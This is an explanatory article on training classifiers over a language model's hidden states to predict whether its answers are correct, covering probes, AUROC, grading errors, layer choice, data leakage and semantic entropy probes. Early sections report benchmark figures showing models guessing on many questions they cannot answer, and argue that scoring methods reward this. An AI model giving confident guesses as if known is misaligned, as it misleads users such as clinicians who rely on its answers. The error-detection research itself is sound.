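# Internal activation signals that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

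## Hidden states, probes and the decision to rely on an answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which don't appear in the answer. Some of these activations tend to differ between right and wrong answers. Since 2022, researchers have trained classifiers on them to estimate how likely a model is to be correct.

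The estimate matters because someone has to decide what to do with the answer. Suppose a nurse asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug and gets a number. The nurse, or software between the nurse and the model, can use the number, withhold it, or send it to a pharmacist to check. Knowing that the model is right nine times in ten is not enough to decide what to do with this particular number. That decision requires a signal that distinguishes this query from the others before anyone has looked up the correct dose.

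Current models do not reliably decline when they lack the answer. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

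*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the test, defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is therefore different from the share of answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right. Eleven per cent of the remaining 42% is a little under 5%, so about one in fourteen of its definite answers was wrong. For Opus 5.5, the calculation uses the firm's net score, which works out as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50% imply that Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so about one in five of its definite answers was wrong.

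So Opus gave more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Someone who could tell, query by query, which answers were right would prefer Opus, but otherwise they might well prefer Carbon.

These are hard questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models presumably do better on everyday queries. The rates also vary by model and effort setting. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the current version, the rate is 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses on 11% at its high effort setting and on 4% at medium. Models may guess partly because of how developers measure progress. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones reward models for attempting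 every question, and give laboratories a reason to train them to do so.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

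A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Both models in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) had 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so each token had 32 hidden states, or 131,072 numbers in total. Anyone using them has to choose a token and a layer, or a way to combine several.

Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's hidden states may register whether a statement is true because this helps the model predict what comes next. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is a remark that people used to believe this, whereas after the true version, the text is more likely to move on to other planets.

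The model may still write the false statement despite that mark, because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has written "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of" has started plausibly, since many African countries have names of that form. But Morocco is a kingdom, so no correct ending is left, and the model finishes with Niger. Chance can also lead to a false statement, because models usually sample the next token from the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

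### A linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A standard function then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the bias. For example, a toy hidden state of (1.0, 0.5), with weights (1.5, −0.8) and a bias of −0.2, gives a sum of 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, which the function turns into about 0.71. If the probe was trained on labels recording whether the model's answers were right, 0.71 is the probe's estimate of the chance that this answer is right. A sum of zero would give 0.5.

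A real probe on the models above has 4,096 weights, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. Training finds weights and a bias that give high values to the examples labelled correct and low values to the rest. Running the trained probe takes a few thousand multiplications, while the model performs billions for every token.

Some classifiers in this literature are nonlinear. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers, and *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Such classifiers can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. But they can also do more computation of their own, which makes it harder to tell what information was already present in the hidden state in usable form.

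### What AUROC measures

Most papers evaluate these scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC of around 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUROC of 1.

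AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83, although the probabilities now mean something different. AUROC also doesn't give the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer. If the nurse's software accepts everything above 0.5, it accepts the answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and one of the three is wrong. If the model then faces harder questions, so that there are ten wrong answers at 0.6 and ten at 0.2, with the same three correct ones, fifty of the sixty pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the software now accepts twelve answers, and ten of them are wrong. Choosing the cut-off, and how many queries to leave unanswered as a result, is a separate problem.

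### Signals that need no hidden states

Only those who run a model or hold its weights can access its hidden states. A customer who reaches the model over the internet sees the text and perhaps some token probabilities. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) sort detectors by the information they use: black-box methods use only the text, gray-box methods add the probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internals. They call everything outside the internals, including the prompt, output-side information.

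Token probabilities require the least extra computation of these output-side signals, because the model computes them anyway, but they are hard to interpret. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so a short false sentence in ordinary words can easily have a higher probability than a true one full of rare names.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by measuring how widely the answers differ in meaning. Both methods require running the model several times per question.

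Another option is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer. Liu and colleagues asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on trivia questions. Llama 2 13B's ratings of its own answers separated right from wrong with 59.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. The best classifier on its hidden states reached 67.9%. Hidden states did better than stated confidence for most of the six models, but for Llama 3 8B, stated confidence scored 78.9% and hidden states 75.9%.

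The text of an answer can also help predict whether it is correct, through its length, its format and the particular name or number it gives. The question can help too, since some questions are harder than others. A classifier can learn that a model tends to get questions about minor medieval bishops wrong without access to the model's internal activations.

Li and colleagues found that hidden states can predict errors very well on their own and still improve only slightly on a detector that already combines the output-side signals. A probe should therefore be judged by how much it adds to such a detector, because a high AUROC for the probe alone doesn't show that it is needed.

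### Truth, recognition and correctness

Papers on internal signals often use similar language for three different questions. To see the differences, suppose someone asks a model which country the town of Tiztoutine is in.

- **Is a statement true?** "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa" is true whoever writes it, and it does not answer the question.
- **Does the model recognise the subject?** The name may be familiar enough for the model to place the town in Africa, while the country it gives is still wrong.
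- **Is this answer right?** If the model replies "Niger", it is not.

The decision to use, withhold or check an answer depends on whether the answer is correct. Evidence about truth or recognition may help determine that, but researchers need to measure how much it helps.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to predict whether a statement is true from a model's hidden states at one layer. Their dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They generated most of the sentences from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as another element's number in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1." They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. If they had tested it on a topic used in training, it could have scored well by learning only which facts about cities, for example, go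 together.

Of the five layers tested in OPT-6.7b, the 20th of 32 gave the highest average accuracy, 71%, compared with 64% for the last layer. On a second model, the average reached 83%. The same classifier was only 54% accurate when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which is some evidence that the signal did not simply come from surface features of the text. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples and asking for a verdict also gave 54% accuracy.

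Those results are respectable for 2023, but accuracy on the 20th layer ranged from 81% for cities to 61% for animals. The test sentences were also composed by people or ChatGPT, and half were false by design. A model's own mistakes differ from falsehoods made by shuffling the rows of a table, because they are statements to which the model assigned enough probability to generate them.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had come closer to the question of whether an answer is right. In one approach, the model wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. This estimate is an output-side signal. In the other, the model predicted whether it would be able to answer a question before proposing any answer. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

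The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and used the fraction that were right as the training target. An extra output on the model, called a value head, learned to predict this fraction, P(IK), from the last token of the question. On trivia questions it had not seen, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. The prediction also changed sensibly with context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

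P(IK) is a score for a question, so it is the same for every answer the model gives to that question. When the score is two thirds, a third of the model's answers are still wrong, and P(IK) can't be used to tell which ones. A high value also doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

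They trained the entire model along with the new output, so their classifier is also not a probe in the sense used here. Its results show what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than its hidden states contained before that training. After training on trivia alone, the classifier ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.194, close to the 0.25 that results from predicting 50% every time. When the training tasks included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only to 0.987.

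Kadavath and colleagues worried that P(IK) might track how hard a question is for any model, so they tested two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data. On the questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B got right, B averaged 0.477 and A 0.408. Each model's average was higher on the questions it alone got right, but by only five to seven percentage points. Much of the remaining signal could be general difficulty, which a classifier can estimate from a question's wording without access to the model's internals.

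## Training a probe to predict correctness

To train a correctness probe, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, record the hidden states produced during each answer, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a small classifier to the hidden states at a chosen token and layer, and test it on questions not used in training. Fitting the classifier takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Grading the answers and keeping the test questions separate take more care, and mistakes in either step can make a useless probe look accurate.

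### Questions and answers

The training questions need reference answers, and the model has to get a fair number right and a fair number wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) chose their datasets for *No Answer Needed* on that basis and avoided multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess labels a hidden state "correct" even though it may contain nothing useful.

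The probe should be trained on answers that the model itself generated. Researchers have often used true and false statements written for the purpose, as Azaria and Mitchell did, but Servedio and colleagues (2025) argue that such synthetic data limits how well the findings generalize to model-generated text.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues generated one answer per question at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so each question has a single, fixed label. Deployed models usually sample, and if a model gets a question right six times in ten, the label from a single sampled answer depends on chance. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by training on the fraction of sampled answers that were right, but this requires generating many times as many answers.

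Researchers also have to decide how to treat replies such as "I don't know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, whereas Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, excluded them. Excluding them makes the test harder. Refusals are easy to spot from the text, so a probe's ability to separate them from correct answers shouldn't count for much.

### Grading the answers

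The simplest grader is a string match, which counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. It rejects synonyms, such as "Holland" when the reference is "Netherlands". It also accepts "It is not Hartford but Bridgeport" as the capital of Connecticut, because the answer contains "Hartford".

ROUGE-L is a softer match. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, then combines the share of the reference and the share of the answer that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Hartford", the answer "The capital is Hartford" covers all of it, but only one of the answer's four words matches, so it scores 0.4. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 0.29. Both answers are correct, but only the shorter one passes with a cut-off of 0.3, and neither passes with a cut-off of 0.5. The wrong answer "4 March 1961" scores 0.67 against the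 reference "4 March 1962" and passes with either cut-off.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that published work on error detectors uses both cut-offs. In their study, one person graded 900 answers from three models, and a second graded 300 of them. The two graders agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between ROUGE-L and the human grades was only about 0.35 to 0.47.

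A judging model, another language model that compares the answer with the reference, handles synonyms better, but its labels depend on its instructions. If it is told to reject anything the reference does not support, it should reject "Hartford, on the Connecticut River", because the reference mentions no river. Valjakka and colleagues call this criterion faithfulness. Under their alternative, factual correctness, an answer is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. For most pairs of judge and answering model, switching from faithfulness to factual correctness brought the labels closer to the human labels.

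No grader can correct for a wrong reference answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues print an example in which the reference gives 1962 as the birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935. The model's answer, 1961, was also wrong, but the grader would have marked the correct year wrong too.

The harm from these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors usually make a probe look worse than it is. If right and wrong answers are equally common and a grader flips 15% of the test labels at random, a probe that ranks every answer perfectly will have a measured AUROC of only 0.85. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that 15% noise in the training labels also limited a fine-tuned detector's performance.

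Systematic errors in the labels are more dangerous than random ones because they can make a probe look better than it is. ROUGE-L favours short answers, so a probe trained on its labels can do well by predicting length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared detectors with a simple count of an answer's tokens or characters. The count was competitive when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when a model graded them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar drop for Eigenscore, a detector that compares the hidden states of several answers. When a judging model replaced ROUGE, Eigenscore's measured performance on one dataset fell by 19.0% for a Llama model and 30.4% for a Mistral model. Unlike Eigenscore, a probe is trained on the grades, so it has more opportunity to learn their bias.

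It is therefore worth having people grade a few hundred of the answers before training anything on the automatic labels.

### Choosing the token

Researchers can save hidden states while the model writes its answer, or afterward by running the question and finished answer through the model again. The files are a manageable size. For each token, the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers, including the vector that enters the first layer. At two bytes per number, saving these vectors for one token from each of 10,000 questions takes about 1.2 gigabytes.

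If the probe uses activations at the last token of the question, it can produce a score before the model has written anything. Software can then send low-scoring questions elsewhere without generating an answer first. But, like P(IK), the score doesn't depend on which answer the model goes on to give, so if the model sometimes says "Hartford" and sometimes "Bridgeport", both answers get the same score.

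A probe on the last token of the answer can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because that token's hidden state draws on everything before it. But answers often run on. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes endings that repeat themselves or drift away from the question, which affect the final token's hidden state.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes detected errors considerably better at the tokens that state the answer than at the end of the question or the end of the output. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, a city on the Connecticut River", those are the tokens of "Hartford". A deployed system must first find those tokens, usually by calling another language model, and *Automatic Layer Selection* considers this step impractical. The paper instead uses the last token of the first sentence, which is easy to find and comes before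 most of the drift.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) instead averages the hidden states over all the answer's tokens. This avoids having to pick a single token, but in a long answer the few tokens that matter contribute little to the average.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and compare the probes on held-out questions. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, fits one logistic regression per layer and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, a set of questions used for neither training nor the final test.

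Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions solely for choosing which layer to probe. Their probes did poorly in early layers and stopped improving at around the midpoint. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 44 of 64 in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found the best layer between 56% and 70% of the way through each of five smaller models.

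A plausible explanation is that the early layers have not yet combined the words of the question. To estimate whether a model can give A. A. Milne's year of birth, a probe needs a vector that reflects both the name and the fact that the question asks for a date. The last layers turn the vector into a prediction of the next token, and information that doesn't help with that prediction may be lost. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this account, since its best layer was 76 of 80. But where the curve is nearly flat, small differences determine which layer scores highest, so the exact layer number means little.

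### Fitting the probe

Logistic regression uses the formula for $p$ given earlier, the estimated chance that an answer is right. Training chooses the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. The sum penalises confident mistakes. An estimate of 0.71 adds 0.34 to the sum if the answer was right and 1.24 if it was wrong. The last term, whose strength $\lambda$ the researcher sets, penalises large weights.

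That last term matters because a linear probe with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred training examples can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Its accuracy on the training set therefore isn't evidence that it can predict correctness. Another remedy is to compress the hidden states first. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* reduces each one to its coordinates along the 16 directions in which the hidden states vary most, so the probe has only 16 weights and a bias to fit.

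The difference-of-means direction is simpler still. It requires only two averages, the mean hidden state for correct answers and the mean for wrong ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the point halfway between the two means. Suppose the mean is (1.2, 0.4) for correct answers and (0.4, 1.0) for wrong ones. The direction $w$ is then (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1, and the halfway point is (0.8, 0.7). A new hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) differs from the halfway point by (0.2, −0.2), so its score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the mean for correct answers. The score isn't a probability, unlike the output of logistic regression.

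Taking the difference of means ignores how the hidden states vary around those means. If one number in the hidden state varies widely with the length of the question, that variation directly affects the score, while logistic regression can learn to give that number little weight. The simpler method is enough when labels are scarce, or when the aim is to find out whether a usable direction exists. Armstrong and colleagues fitted both to the same fifty labelled questions, and the two methods' accuracies were within 2.1 percentage points of each other, which is good evidence that the choice matters little for small training sets. With thousands of labels, logistic regression can benefit more from its extra flexibility.

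The examples used for the two means also determine what the direction measures. Armstrong and colleagues first took the mean for questions followed by a correct answer, subtracted the mean for questions followed by no answer, and used the resulting direction to choose among the options in school science questions. With the small model Gemma 2 2B, this method picked the right option 27.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The direction mostly measured whether there was any answer at all. When they subtracted the mean for questions followed by a wrong answer instead, accuracy rose to 66.5%.

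### Predicting success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference of means to test how well a single direction generalizes to other kinds of questions. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, they computed a direction from trivia questions, using activations at the last token before the answer, and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. Four sets covered the countries where cities are located, the birth years of notable people, Olympic gold medals and simple arithmetic. The fifth was GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.

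They compared the direction with two signals that need no hidden states. The first was stated confidence, for which they asked each model how likely it was to answer the question correctly, from 0 to 100%. For the second, they used a separate OpenAI model to convert the text of the trivia questions into vectors, then trained a classifier on those vectors. The classifier's only information about the answering model was which questions it got right.

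The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 (0.76–0.85) | 0.57 (0.50–0.64) |
| Notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 (0.58–0.72) | 0.58 (0.50–0.64) |
| Cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 (0.66–0.71) | 0.63 (0.50–0.76) |
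| Arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 (0.34–0.53) | 0.61 (0.50–0.91) |
| Medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 (0.57–0.64) | 0.55 (0.50–0.67) |
| GSM8K | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 (0.56–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.60) |

On the four factual sets, the direction predicted correctness better than stated confidence did for every model. Stated confidence was often a poor predictor. Llama 3.1 8B's had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on all four sets, as happens when a model gives nearly the same figure every time. On arithmetic, however, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest model, reached 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

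On new trivia questions, a classifier that used only the question text beat the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible version built from decision trees beat it for all six. So if a deployed system's queries closely resemble the training questions, this probe may be worse than a text classifier. The direction did better than the text classifier when the subject changed. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics the model was bad at, which is little help in predicting whether the model will correctly give a wrestler's birth year or the product of 531 and 955.

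Training the probe on about 160 trivia questions was enough to find a robust direction, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Questions that got this reply had very low scores, generally lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may therefore measure something like confidence. Their training procedure probably contributed to the low scores, because it counted these replies as wrong, which shifted the mean for wrong answers towards them.

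Individual scores also fit that reading. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years late. High scores seem to go with famous names, and a model can recognise a famous name without giving the right date.

The direction trained on trivia worked well on sums such as 927 plus 855 but failed on GSM8K, where it was no better than chance for Llama 3.3 70B. For GSM8K, the models had to give the final number straight away, with no working, and got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. The hidden states on GSM8K did contain some usable information, since classifiers with a direction trained on GSM8K itself were 65% to 67% accurate, compared with about 50% for those trained on trivia.

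A probe can have a good AUROC on a new subject even when its old cut-off no longer works there. For Ministral 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities. When they turned it into a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off chosen on trivia, its accuracy on cities was 50.0%, because the scores had shifted as a group while still ranking the questions well. Accuracy was 77.4% when both the direction and the cut-off were learned from cities.

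### Answers the model encodes but does not give

Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models at many tokens and layers, on tasks that included trivia, common-sense reasoning and mathematics. The correctness signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the tokens that stated the answer. This may be because the probe predicts different things at different points. At the end of the question, it can estimate only whether the model is likely to succeed. Once the model has written an answer, such as "Hartford", the probe can use what the model encodes about that answer to the question.

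Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states could help choose a better answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers, scored each with the probe and kept the one with the highest score. If 24 of the 30 answers are Bridgeport and four are Hartford, the correct answer, a majority vote returns Bridgeport, and the model's single most probable answer is most likely Bridgeport too. The probe can still select Hartford by giving it the highest score. The researchers found cases like this, and the probe helped most on questions where the model's sampled answers showed no preference for the correct one.

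These cases matter more than the average AUROC to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Agreement between samples would make Bridgeport look safe, but a low probe score would give a warning that the text doesn't. The method can only choose among answers the model produces, so it can't pick Hartford if Hartford never appears in the 30 samples.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar gap by training two probes on the same hidden states. One predicted the right option and was consistently more accurate than the model's own choices. The other predicted the option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy. The first probe was trained on labelled questions from the same benchmark, and the model was not. Some of the probe's advantage could therefore come from learning regularities in the benchmark, or from correcting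 a bias in the model such as choosing option A too often. Its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model had the right answer and failed to use it.

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, where they generally predicted correctness no better than the answer's token probabilities. A probe trained on one set of factual questions did reasonably well on another, and probes transferred somewhat among common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate encodings of truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

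Training on different datasets also tends to produce different directions. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from science questions, high-school biology and a test of common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the directions were close to perpendicular, so a score along one carries almost no information about a score along another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found much the same among their smaller datasets, with cities and notable people as a partial exception. They interpreted this as a sign that some directions had picked up cues specific to a dataset rather than correctness. It is hard to tell from transfer results alone whether that is the case or whether the directions do track correctness but differ between datasets. Either way, a probe's training questions should require the same skills as the queries it will be used on.

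### Leaks, imbalance and shortcuts

A leak occurs when information about the test questions gets into the training data. Large question sets often contain near-duplicates, such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "*Emma* is a novel by which author?" If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by matching the new hidden state to one from training. The same problem arises when a researcher samples ten answers to each question and then splits the answers at random. The remedy is to split by question and keep paraphrases together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) grouped all answers to a question, and also fixed the detector and every threshold before generating any data. For questions built from templates, holding out a whole topic is safer.

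Choosing the probe's layer by its score on the test set is a less obvious form of leakage. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that for Llama 3.3 70B, picking the layer that did best on GSM8K would have raised the AUROC on that dataset from 0.499, which is about chance, to 0.625. On arithmetic, the same step would have raised it from 0.835 to 0.979. Some of the gain may be real, since mathematics could rely on different layers from trivia, but confirming that would require testing the chosen layers on new questions. For Ministral 8B, the best layer on GSM8K was layer 2, where the model has barely begun to process the question, so the result is more likely to reflect luck or some surface feature of the problem than an early estimate of success.

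Class imbalance means that right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse. One of the six models got only 10.7% of GSM8K right, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 89.3% accurate. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, which is one reason to report AUROC. Many researchers balance the training set, but this changes what the probe's output means. If a model is right 90% of the time in use but its probe was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an answer that the probe scores at 0.5 has a 90% chance of being right, because that score means the evidence favours neither side and so leaves the base rate unchanged. Results are also uncertain when errors are rare. One comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection* had 45 wrong answers among 412, and the estimated gain in AUROC from hidden states was 0.243, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365.

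A probe can also predict correctness by detecting a simple property of the question, such as its length. Longer questions may be harder, and hidden states carry information about length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied probes to programming tasks and found that prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. To check that the probe was not just measuring length, the study fitted a straight line predicting each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remains can no longer use a linear relationship with length.

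Topic is harder to subtract because it doesn't reduce to one number, but control probes can measure its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to test for a different shortcut, the position of a hidden state within a chain of reasoning. To test for topic, a researcher would shuffle the correctness labels among the questions on each topic and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. Shuffling preserves the model's accuracy on each topic, such as medieval bishops or film stars, but not which questions it gets right. If the original probe predicts the true labels of new questions no better than this control does, it is only recognising topics.

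For small models, a correctness probe may mostly detect a question's topic and difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* found that topic and difficulty category explained most of the signal, and that hidden states added about three percentage points or less. Such a probe could still be useful for routing queries, but a list of weak topics would do nearly as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) pursue this doubt further by training classifiers on other models' hidden states for the same questions.

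## Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Training a correctness probe requires graded answers, and grading is slow and prone to error. Researchers can instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy, which they calculate from the model's answers without knowing which ones are right. This probe estimates how much the model's answers to a question would differ in meaning. Its estimate helps predict correctness only if the model tends to be inconsistent on the questions it gets wrong.

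### Calculating semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

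The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model judges this with the question in view, because "Hartford" means the same as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" only as a reply to a question about the capital.
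3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares:

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the fraction of the answers in group $k$. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut ten times and answers Bridgeport six times, Hartford three times and New Haven once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

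Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, whether they are all Hartford or all Bridgeport. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the result does not depend on which group is right.

This is the discrete version of the measure. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated over exact wordings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, reached 0.691. A correctness probe reached 0.687, but it was a fairly weak baseline because it was trained on only 400 questions per set and used hidden states from the end of the network, which is often not the best place to read them.

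The method can group answers wrongly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Questions with many right answers cause a similar problem. If a model is asked ten times to name a town in Connecticut and gives a different one each time, the entropy is at its maximum even though every answer is right.

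### Training on high and low entropy

Sampling-based methods typically need five to ten answers per query, so they take five to ten times as much compute as answering once. Grouping the answers takes more compute, because ten answers form 45 pairs and a judge may have to check each pair in both directions.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, incur this cost only once, on a set of training questions. For each question, they generate one answer by always taking the most probable token, and save its hidden states. They then sample ten more answers, calculate the semantic entropy $H_j$ and label it high or low. The threshold $\gamma$ between the two is the one that minimises the squared error within the groups:

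$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma} \left[ \sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma} (H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\geq\gamma} (H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2 \right]$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the average entropies of the two groups. For example, take four questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90 and 1.61. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total squared error of about 0.31, while either of the other possible splits gives more than 0.4. The question about Connecticut, at 0.90, therefore counts as high.

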